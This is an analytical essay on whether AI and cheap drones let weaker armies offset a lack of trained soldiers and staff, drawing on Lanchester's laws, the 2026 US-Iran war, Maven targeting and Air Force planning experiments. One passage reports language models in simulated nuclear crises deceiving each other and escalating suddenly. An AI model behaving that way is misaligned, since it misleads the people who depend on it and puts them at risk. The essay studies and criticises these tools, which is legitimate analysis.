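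How soon everyone could have this ability depends on how quickly the models that anyone can download catch up with the best ones. AISI found that downloadable models had trailed the best models in cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it warned that they might not repeat the best models' latest jumps. If they catch up, a weak state could attack much as a strong one does. It could also use the same models to find holes in its own networks before attackers do, but it would need competent staff to close them on every system it wants to protect.

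## Can numbers make up for skill?

An army whose operators are less skilled than the enemy's can still send more machines. Cheap weapons make this affordable, and the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues argues that AI will make it even more affordable. In theory, an army can easily calculate how many extra machines make up for a given gap in quality, using a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War.

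### The square law

Lanchester imagined two forces in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the argument in a few steps. Suppose R red units and G green units are still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. Red therefore loses gG units an hour, and green loses rR:

dR/dt = −gG

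dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time and leaves dR/dG = gG/rR, or rR dR = gG dG. Adding up these small losses over the whole battle (integrating) gives:

rR² − gG² = constant

The gap between rR² and gG² therefore stays the same throughout the battle. If rR² starts larger, it stays larger, so only green can run out of units. A side's fighting strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

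Numbers count twice because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and also gives the enemy twice as many targets, so each unit lasts longer. Doubling the quality of each unit's shooting brings only the first benefit. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 2 × 2 = 4 and green's is 3, so red wins.

If skill only means better shooting, a much smaller advantage in numbers can offset it in this model. In the earlier invented example, the trained drone crews hit three times as often as the untrained ones. If such crews hunted each other, the untrained side would need √3, or about 1.7, times as many crews to match the trained side. If AI complements skill and the ratio of hit rates rises to 3.6, the untrained side would need 1.9 times as many. If AI substitutes for skill and the ratio falls close to 1, the untrained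 side would need only about 4% more.

### 300 aircraft against 950

RAND applies the square law to a battle in the air. In the version that ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes, one side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other has 950 cheaper, simpler drones. Each of the 300 is nine times as lethal as one of the 950. The cheaper side breaks even at √9, or three, times the numbers, which is 900 aircraft. With 950, the fighting strengths are:

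Superior side: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Cheaper side: 950² = 902,500

The cheaper side wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference. It loses 646 aircraft and destroys 300, so the better aircraft shoot down more than two for each one lost, even though they lose the battle.

The cheaper side can afford this. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 stealth fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. At that ratio, the 950 cheaper aircraft cost about as much as 202 of the superior ones, a third less than the fleet they destroy. Their losses cost about as much as 137 of the superior aircraft.

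The result is close, since a lethality advantage of just over 10 instead of 9 would reverse it. But the side with cheaper aircraft has spent less. If it spent as much as its opponent, it could field 1,410 aircraft against 300, and the superior aircraft would then need to be about 22 times as lethal (4.7²) to draw.

RAND takes the 9-to-1 figure from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, so the Americans needed about three Mustangs for each jet. RAND suggests that 9 to 1 is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent of similar standing. According to The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, earlier RAND work gave China's opponent a 27-to-1 advantage, and China still won through numbers. By the square law, offsetting that advantage would take about 5.2 times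 as many aircraft.

AI matters to this calculation mainly because an autonomous aircraft needs no pilot training, and it can be smaller and cheaper without a cockpit, ejection seat or life support. According to RAND, an air force could treat such aircraft more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than its opponent, but with autonomous aircraft it might spend less.

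ScienceBlog's example shows that numbers can beat better machines. Neither fleet in it has pilots, so the 9-to-1 advantage measures how good the aircraft are. The example applies to skill only if a better pilot affects the battle as a better aircraft does, by destroying more of the enemy per hour. If so, air forces whose advantage lies in their pilots have a serious problem, because a state with no experienced pilots could in principle buy the 950 aircraft.

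### How many can fight at once

In the square law every unit fights from the start. Suppose the 950 arrive in two waves of 475 because they take off from different bases. The superior side beats the first wave and has about 255 aircraft left, then beats the second and has about 200 left. The cheaper side has lost all 950, although the aircraft on both sides are the same as before. MacKay makes the same point with his smaller example, and adds that the side with fewer but better units should avoid a general mêlée and fight the enemy in parts. Much of the training of commanders and staffs is in dividing an enemy like this and keeping their own side together.

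Basing also limits how many aircraft can fight. When the United States was debating whether to buy a few advanced F-15s or many simpler fighters, Lambeth pointed out in *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning* that ramp space, deck space, bases and aircrews all restrict how many cheap fighters an air force can use. Autonomy removes only the aircrew limit. Range is another limit. FPV drones reach about 20 miles, so the millions that matter so much in Ukraine would have been useless to the Americans in a war across the Persian Gulf.

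Range can also help the larger side. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports simulations of one drone swarm attacking another. If the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the attacking swarm effectively becomes 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to the scenario simulated, but it suggests that good shooting can't make up for a defender's weapons having too short a range.

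The square law also assumes aimed fire. Soldiers firing blindly into a wood hit more often when there are more enemies in it. Extra soldiers then still add to their own side's fire but no longer dilute the enemy's, so strength is quality multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared. Under this linear law, it takes nine times the numbers to offset a 9-to-1 advantage in quality.

| | Aimed fire (square law) | Unaimed fire (linear law) |
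|---|---|---|
| Cheap aircraft needed to match 300 superior ones | 900 | 2,700 |
| Their cost, counted in superior aircraft | about 190 | about 570 |
| Result of 300 against 950 | Cheaper side wins with about 304 left | Superior side wins with about 194 left |

Under the linear law, numbers are no longer a bargain, because 2,700 cheap aircraft cost nearly twice as much as the 300 they would match. An army can also influence which law applies. MacKay advises tank crews to shoot from dispersed, disguised positions, such as the edge of a wood, so that they can aim while the enemy has to fire blindly. Spreading out over twice the area also halves the number of hits from the enemy's blind fire.

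RAND's chapter on hiding and finding weakens its case for numbers. RAND expects AI to help the side that hides, by directing swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when satellites aren't overhead. If that works, the enemy will fire blind more often, and large numbers of cheap weapons will be worth less than the square law implies.

The square law describes real battles poorly, even the aerial combat Lanchester designed it for. Massing aircraft didn't bring the advantage it predicts in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war or the Korean War. MacKay also cites a study of many battles by the analyst Dean Hartley, whose exponents imply that effectiveness mattered more than numbers. With those exponents, a force would need about 23 times as many units to overcome a 9-to-1 advantage in effectiveness. But other battles give very different exponents, and MacKay concludes that models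 fitted this way are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

Biddle's theory implies a deeper objection, that tactics change how many units are exposed to fire. The cavalry troop at 73 Easting had 21 vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi ones and lost at most one. For the square law to give that result, each American vehicle would have had to be at least 116 times as effective as an Iraqi one. Nobody thinks the American tank was 116 times better. Much of the Iraqi force hardly took part in the fight, which Biddle attributes mostly to a lack of skill.

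This also suggests that RAND's ceiling of 9 to 1 may hold only between opponents of similar competence, since an army that makes serious mistakes can do much worse. An army using cheap aircraft to beat a skilled enemy would have to be competent enough to get most of them into the fight together.

### Salvos and defences

Attack drones behave more like missiles than like rifles or tanks. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that they come in salvos, which defenders can intercept, while Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed equations for ships firing missile salvos at each other. In simplified form, a salvo's effect is the number of accurate weapons launched minus the number the defender stops.

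Suppose the defences of an air base can stop 80 drones in one attack. If the enemy sends 100, 20 get through. If it sends 200, 120 get through, so doubling the attack produces six times as many hits. Better-trained crews who can stop 90 would cut the hits from 20 to 10 in the smaller attack, but only from 120 to 110 in the larger one. In this invented case, skill prevents a large share of the hits when the defences can stop most of the drones, but only a small share when most get through.

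Davis calculates that a military could buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that is 13 hits. A single drone operator can also attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to shoot back.

Davis doesn't conclude that the bigger force wins, though, because a large formation within reach of enemy drones attracts more of them. Troops have to spread out, come together quickly to take an objective, and spread out again. Lanchester's advice to concentrate applies only during the short assault, once the troops have suppressed the enemy's drones. Large numbers of cheap weapons thus make it harder for an army to use large numbers of soldiers, and moving troops this way takes a lot of training.

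### The war with Iran

The 2026 war set expensive American weapons and highly trained crews against large numbers of cheap Iranian weapons. In the 39-day opening campaign, from 28 February to 8 April, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets and Iran launched 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. Neither side has won. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two temporary pauses in the fighting by August and no lasting agreement. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first.

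Iran's mass attacks did most of their damage to its opponents' budgets and stockpiles. According to *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, Iran knew that it couldn't keep American and Israeli aircraft out, so it tried to use up the two countries' expensive interceptors with cheaper munitions. Within two weeks the Pentagon was moving air defences from the Pacific to the Middle East.

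The best-known image of this exchange is a $3.9 million Patriot missile destroying a drone worth $50,000 or less. CSIS's *Last Rounds* found that American forces rarely used Patriots this way, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. The Americans mostly lacked cheap interceptors, so they shot drones down with guns on helicopters and aircraft, and with air-to-air missiles that cost up to about $1 million each. The most expensive of these missiles still cost at least 20 times as much as the drone. Patriots were needed mainly against ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon counters well. Much of the drain on the best interceptors therefore came from Iranian missiles, a much older threat than cheap drones.

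Even so, the United States used a large share of its newest Patriot interceptors. According to figures in Small Wars Journal, it had 2,330 before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them, worth about $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion. At the same average rate, the rest would have lasted another 25 to 47 days. Rogelberg (2026) reports that the Pentagon used about $24 billion worth of major munitions in the first seven weeks. In May, the Pentagon's estimate of the whole war's cost reached $29 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Research Service says 42 U.S. aircraft were lost or damaged*.

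CSIS judges that the United States still has enough munitions to continue this war, but that rebuilding stocks of the seven most important types will take one to four years. The danger is that a war with China could start before then. An army can be far more skilled than its enemy and still run out of missiles.

### Aircraft losses and control of the air

American crews kept flying over Iran while losing few crewed aircraft. In *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized*, Ellis-Jones (2026) counted 39 aircraft lost in more than 13,000 flights during the opening campaign. More than 60% of the lost aircraft were drones. Five crewed fighters were lost in flight, three of them to friendly fire. The other two were an F-15E and an A-10. Scharre's figure of at least eight aircraft destroyed or damaged by Iranian attacks is best read as a minimum.

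The losses have since grown. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 U.S. aircraft reportedly lost or damaged since February. A breakdown by cause is more informative than the total.

| Aircraft lost or damaged, February to early October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed, all causes (45 were MQ-9 Reapers) | 49 |
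| Crewed, hit on the ground at bases in Jordan and Saudi Arabia | 15 |
| Crewed, destroyed by their own side, by mistake or to prevent capture | 9 |
| Crewed, crashes and accidents | 3 |
| Crewed, lost or damaged on combat and rescue missions | 5 |

Eight of the 15 aircraft hit on the ground were F-15s that soon returned to service, but the others included five tankers and an E-3 Sentry, a rare radar aircraft that directs other aircraft in battle. Iranian attacks also hit several American radars. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide its THAAD missile defence system, so losing even a few would be serious. Iran did better against expensive stationary equipment than against crews in the air. Hughes's equations predict something like this, because a force that concentrates its strength in a few valuable units can lose much of it to one salvo that gets through.

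Controlling the air also made American attacks much cheaper. A stealthy JASSM missile, which an aircraft can launch from far outside the reach of air defences, costs $2.6 million. A bomb with a guidance kit delivers the same 1,000-pound payload for less than $100,000, but the aircraft has to fly much closer. According to CSIS, American forces switched largely to the cheaper weapons after destroying enough Iranian air defences. Skilled crews thus helped the United States field accurate weapons cheaply and in large numbers, as Horowitz expects weaker states to do with drones. LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000, but the United States had too few to match Iran's salvos.

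Iran couldn't keep up its early numbers either. It launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but within a week its drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90%. American and Israeli strikes on launchers and stores probably explain part of the fall, but Iran may also have been saving weapons for a longer war. It still had enough left to hit an air base in Jordan in September.

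The extent of American control is less certain. FPRI quotes Petraeus as saying that Iran could not prevent "air supremacy", while World War Wings' *16 US Military Aircraft Lost Since Operation Epic Fury Began* reports that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, described air superiority over Iran as only localised. Either description is consistent with Iran seldom stopping American aircraft from reaching their targets.

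None of this isolates the effect of skill, because the Americans also had far better aircraft, more money and Israel's help. Their success in the air doesn't show how a skilled force would do against an unskilled one with the same machines. Skill also didn't prevent every mistake, as friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es.

The war is an even weaker test of cheap AI. Iran got its results mostly with missiles, simple long-range drones and, at sea, mines. Parked tankers and radars stay in one place, so a drone can reach them by flying to coordinates entered before launch, without having to recognise them. The better-documented use of AI was by the United States, in choosing targets. Iran's campaign is good evidence for the first part of RAND's argument, that large numbers of cheap weapons can exhaust a richer opponent, but it provides little evidence about whether software can replace a trained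 force.

### Winning battles without winning the war

Scharre points out in Foreign Affairs that the United States, though much stronger than Iran, had not achieved its aims by June. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders, but the regime survived and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In November Iran still claimed control of the strait, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

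Biddle's theory covers only battles, and Lanchester's equations describe a fight that ends when one side has nothing left, so neither is a good guide to this outcome. Iran needs only to make the crossing dangerous to keep ships away from the strait. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports Iranian claims that tankers were still striking mines there despite American protection. A skilled navy can escort ships and clear mines, but it has to succeed almost every time, while Iran can deter shipping with the few cheap weapons that get through.

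## Can AI stand in for trained staffs and commanders?

The American crews who flew over Iran followed plans that staffs had made. A staff is the group of officers who work out what a commander's force should do and then write the orders. Good staffs take a long time to build because officers spend years in schools and junior posts before they can plan for a division. But most staff work is reading, calculating and writing, and software is much better at these than at trench fighting.

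### From one order to the next

Suppose a brigade receives an order to seize a river crossing by Thursday. Its staff begins with what the US Army calls mission analysis. The officers list the tasks, including unstated ones such as clearing the road to the river. They work out what the brigade has and lacks, estimate where the enemy is and what he will probably do, and write down their assumptions. They then draft several courses of action and play each out against an imagined enemy. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into an order for each battalion.

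Software can now do parts of most of these steps. An account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a brigade's lead planner talking through a complicated defence for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed it. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had produced a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. But the staff was already in its twelfth hour of planning, so the tool was writing up a plan that the officers had mostly worked out.

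*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way, while two others did the same analysis with language models set up to act as different staff officers. The fourteen took about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of officers' time in total. The two took two hours, or 4 in total, and spent half of that time setting up the models.

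The article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the models couldn't draw. The models also left out some risk assessments because the students' instructions hadn't asked for them. The scale measures similarity to the human briefing, so it gives no credit where the models did better, as they did on the mission statement. However, a teacher and a student at the college wrote the article, and they don't mention any outside judges.

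The two students were also trained officers, who knew what a mission analysis should contain. The experiment shows that two people with that training can do much of the work of fourteen. Another experiment, with two conscripts in their place, would be needed to show whether the training still mattered.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Targeting is staff work done at high speed. It involves finding a possible target, identifying it, checking that an attack would be lawful, ranking it against other targets, assigning it to a gun or aircraft, and assessing the result. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

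CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Before Maven, people moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. By 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image recognition marks a possible target, an analyst checks it, and the software then ranks the available weapons by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

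The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the cell.

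That would be a hundredfold saving in people, but the comparison is loose. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The study doesn't define "performance" or give figures for either cell, perhaps because Maven is still in use. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the Maven cell faced practice targets that didn't hide or shoot back. The figure of 20 leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that helped build the system. Even a tenfold saving, though, would matter a great deal to an army with few trained staff officers.

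Army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Whether that is enough time to check the software's work depends on how often the software is wrong. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes an early test in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Maven has improved a great deal since then.

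The corps's own people contributed to the improvement. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to fix it. The officers who led the project had long operational experience and a good understanding of AI and military contracting, a rare combination. A weaker army that bought the finished software would benefit from their work immediately, but it would have to find people like them to keep the software working in its own climate and against its own enemy.

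### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run the most direct comparisons between people and software, in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams from industry and the Air Force had about two weeks to build planning tools. The organisers then compared the tools with trained crews working without them.

| Experiment | Task | Crews without AI | Software |
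|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Staff decisions in a simulated fight | Baseline | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Longer plans, with routes, fuel and risks | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best system |

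The AI was clearly faster, but the quality of its plans is harder to judge. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people. But a general on the programme told reporters that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. These accounts can both be true, because the crews made plenty of bad plans too, as the 48% in the next experiment suggests.

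Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to the official account, one system's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of those 300 solutions would be bad, and a commander would need a competent officer to avoid them. At 97%, about 9 would be bad, so an officer who can spot a bad plan adds much less. This is the best evidence in the DASH results that AI can substitute for trained staffs. If the best system is right 97% of the time, a badly trained staff could use it and do about twice as well as the Air Force's own crews did without it.

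There are several reasons to be careful with the 97%. It is the best system's result, while the 48% describes typical human work. A fairer comparison would set the best system against the best crew, or the average system against the average crew. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, doesn't give the number of plans or explain who judged them. The organisers also added bad weather by hand, as announcements that an airfield had closed, so the software avoided much of the problem it had in DASH 2. One participating officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

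An army buying an AI system also has to judge whether it works. The Air Force knows which system scored 97% because it had experts who could recognise a workable plan. A weaker army would have to rely on the seller's word or hire such experts itself, though it would need only a few.

Software may do less well in later experiments, or its performance may at least be harder to score. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH for which veteran operators with more than 50 years of combined experience wrote the scenarios. It gives no figures for the share of plans that were workable. The officer who directs the programme says it is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, the kind a staff faces when the enemy does something unexpected.

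### Wargames and an oral exam

Wargames come closer to that because they include an opponent. Early results were discouraging for language models. In one study described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models each ran countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions, and all were prone to sudden escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) then compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the simulated players did. That is a serious weakness in a staff, which has to predict how a particular enemy commander will behave.

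Newer models seem better at this. In the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models playing rival leaders deceived each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. But models played both sides, so the games don't show how they would do against an experienced human.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) put six models through four crisis simulations that student teams at American universities had already played. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. This is evidence that the models choose differently from the students once a crisis develops, but not that they choose worse, since the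 students weren't experts and nobody scored the decisions for quality.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports that an agent built on a language model won about 40% of its games against the platform's demonstration opponents in 16 scenarios of a tactical wargame. In some scenarios it lost every game when playing one side and won nearly all of them when playing the other. A trained officer should do better, but models have improved quickly since then.

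In early 2026, the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave its oral exam to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty panels asked the models questions from the students' list and impromptu follow-ups. All four passed, even though none had seen the course materials. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the AI average or above average compared with graduating students.

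The examiners knew they were marking AI, which may have made them harsher or more easily impressed. The models also made basic mistakes. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement system as current and invented a reference to the college's own curriculum, and Gemini got worse as each session went on. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the exam measures strategic knowledge but not the judgement a commander needs. If so, it doesn't measure that judgement in the students either. At the least, a poor army can now get the book knowledge of a senior staff officer for very little money.

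Two of their colleagues at the college, Wilcox and Metcalf, are more sceptical. Their *AI Command and Staff* (2026) describes a wargame in July 2025 in which one team asked GPT-4o, running on a classified network, for an opening plan. The plan looked sensible but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost. In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan.

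Wilcox and Metcalf argue from this that models can only extend patterns in their training data, while command requires inference about situations without precedent. Their evidence is thin for such a general claim. The students also missed Taiwan, and an experienced facilitator who had watched many groups play the exercise noticed the omission. The example is therefore better evidence for the value of an expert than for a permanent limit on machines. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time they published. Their first example is more useful for judging the substitution reading, because a good logistics officer would have caught the plan's flaw in a few minutes.

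### Choosing targets in Iran

These tools moved from the laboratory to combat in the war with Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. Maven ran Claude, and analysts could ask the system questions in ordinary language.

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports from The Washington Post and The Guardian. According to the Post, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike. Much of this describes the Maven system as a whole, so it isn't clear how much Claude did.

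People still approved the attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said that commanders make the final decisions, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in war against Iran*. How much their approval matters depends on how long they had and what they checked, and the military hasn't published either. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the push for speed could leave planners unable to validate the data.

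The most serious open question concerns an American strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, in which a UN mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven software had recommended the site as a target. Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by then. If both accounts are right, a trained force accepted a terrible recommendation from the software. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined the software's earlier use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

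The speed is better documented, but the first day's 1,000 targets weren't typical. The total had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), so the next five days or so added only about as many as the first. Planners probably had much of the first day's list ready before the war. The campaign averaged roughly 350 strikes a day over its 39 days. Maven with Claude could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, about 14 times that average.

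So finding targets doesn't seem to have limited the campaign for long. The limit was more likely the number of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth hitting. An army without air power like America's could buy the same software and end up with a long list of targets it couldn't strike.

Choosing which targets would help win the war is a different task. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The American staffs were among the most experienced in the world, but they or their political leaders still made this mistake. That makes it hard to use the war as proof that trained people supply the judgement software lacks.

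### What a weaker army could buy

The case that AI can replace trained staff has become fairly strong for the routine parts of staff work. Software that lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000 trained staff saves the American army salaries but gives a weaker army an ability it lacked, so the weaker army gains more. Two officers with language models can produce most of a mission analysis, and software that anyone can download will probably soon do as well as the systems in the 2025 experiments. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that China's strategy makes large, centralised headquarters vulnerable, which also gives small staffs a military advantage.

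The argument that AI complements existing military strengths is stronger for the data that goes into the software. Few armies have anything like 179 streams of intelligence. Commercial satellite companies sell some intelligence to anyone, but they don't sell an ally's intercepts or years of files on a particular enemy. Depending on a supplier can also cause trouble. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon responded by ordering its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. An official admitted that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI company and couldn't easily switch to another's models inside classified systems. A small buyer could have much more trouble, unless it uses downloadable models and has engineers who can run them.

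None of these tests gave the same software to both a good staff and a bad one, so they don't show how far AI narrows the gap between the two. Every person in the American experiments was an officer, a battle manager or a student of strategy, and experts set the problems and marked the answers. The tests therefore compare skilled people with machines, or compare skilled people's work with and without their help.

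A better plan also helps only an army whose units can carry it out. The Russian soldiers Watling describes, who couldn't understand their orders, would have done little better with orders from a perfect staff. If such an army bought an AI staff, it would be most useful for tasks that take few skilled people to carry out, such as assigning drones and missiles to fixed targets.

### Why headquarters can't decide everything

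RAND's researchers expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. If software makes headquarters much faster, they could instead make every decision, and an army could then manage with a brilliant centre and barely trained soldiers. The researchers considered this possibility, and the opposite one of swarms that decide everything for themselves, and expect neither.

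Their reason, as ScienceBlog summarises it, is that a lack of information limits good decisions more than a lack of thinking power. A company commander can see that a bridge is cracked or that the men are exhausted, while headquarters may know that an enemy reserve is moving towards them. AI helps both make better use of what they know, but it doesn't tell either what only the other knows. RAND therefore recommends that the US military use AI in ways that support mission command.

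Drones and sensors now send much of what a unit sees straight back to headquarters, and in Ukraine a colonel can often watch an assault on a screen. This narrows the gap between what headquarters knows and what the unit knows, and it probably lets some armies direct small attacks more closely than before. But the enemy jams the links, cameras don't show morale, and a unit under fire may have only seconds to act.

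RAND's argument is more convincing about where armies will make decisions than about who can make them. If units at the front keep some authority, an army still needs people there who can use it, which favours forces that train their sergeants and captains well. But the same cheap software can advise the captain. A half-trained captain who can describe the cracked bridge to a good model might get a better answer than his own training would have given him, provided the model works without a link to the rear and he knows the crack is worth mentioning.

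## Does the front in Ukraine still reward tactical skill?

Soldiers in Ukraine have to carry out any plan, whether it comes from a staff or its software, under drones that can see and hit almost anything moving within several miles of the front. Both sides have had cheap, accurate weapons in enormous numbers for years. If such weapons make tactical skill less useful, the effect should be easiest to find there. The argument about drones and skill predates AI guidance and began with three smaller wars.

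### Three earlier drone wars

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines three conflicts that commentators had cited as proof that drones were transforming war: the fighting in Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The drones in question were mostly large ones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

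Calcara and colleagues applied Biddle's modern system to air warfare. An aircraft has almost nothing to take cover behind, so it survives by staying undetected. An air defence crew survives in much the same way, by hiding its radar, limiting its transmissions and moving often. In all three wars, drones' success depended heavily on what the defenders did, which suggests that drones do not cancel out skill.

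In Libya, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. General Khalifa Haftar's opposing forces had Russian-made Pantsir air defence vehicles, which at first halted the government's drone operations. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government anti-aircraft missiles and jammers that blinded the Pantsirs, and the government's drones began hitting targets again. Then in May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars and used optical sensors instead. The Turkish equipment could no longer find or jam the Pantsirs, and the crews shot down several drones, but too late to change the campaign.

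In the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers partly by hacking their phones, then attacked them with drones and artillery. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent their messages on paper, Turkey quickly lost its advantage. Both the Syrians in Idlib and Haftar's crews in Libya did better with the same equipment by changing how they behaved, so these two episodes are the study's best evidence that skill mattered.

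It is harder to tell how much skill contributed to the result in Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan converted An-2 propeller aircraft to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed about 60 air defence systems early in the war. This was a clever use of obsolete aircraft, but Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia and had a great deal of Turkish help, and some Armenian radars were too old to detect small drones.

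The battle for Shusha is a clearer case, because fog kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the town unseen, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range. The special forces had artillery support but faced tanks. Armenia conceded the war after the town fell.

Calcara and colleagues conclude that Biddle's system depends much more on technology in the air than on the ground. Their findings also concern large drones, which have since become less important. Russia's layered air defences are so dangerous to these drones that a Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare put the chance of losing an American Gray Eagle at 90%. The small drones that dominate the front fly lower and cost far less, and those defences are poor at stopping them.

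### Tank losses and artillery shells

Biddle applied the same reasoning to Ukraine in a 2023 article for Military Times. He argued that the results were mostly familiar even when the tools were new. People who thought the tank was obsolete pointed to heavy losses in Ukraine, so he compared those losses with the ones in the world wars.

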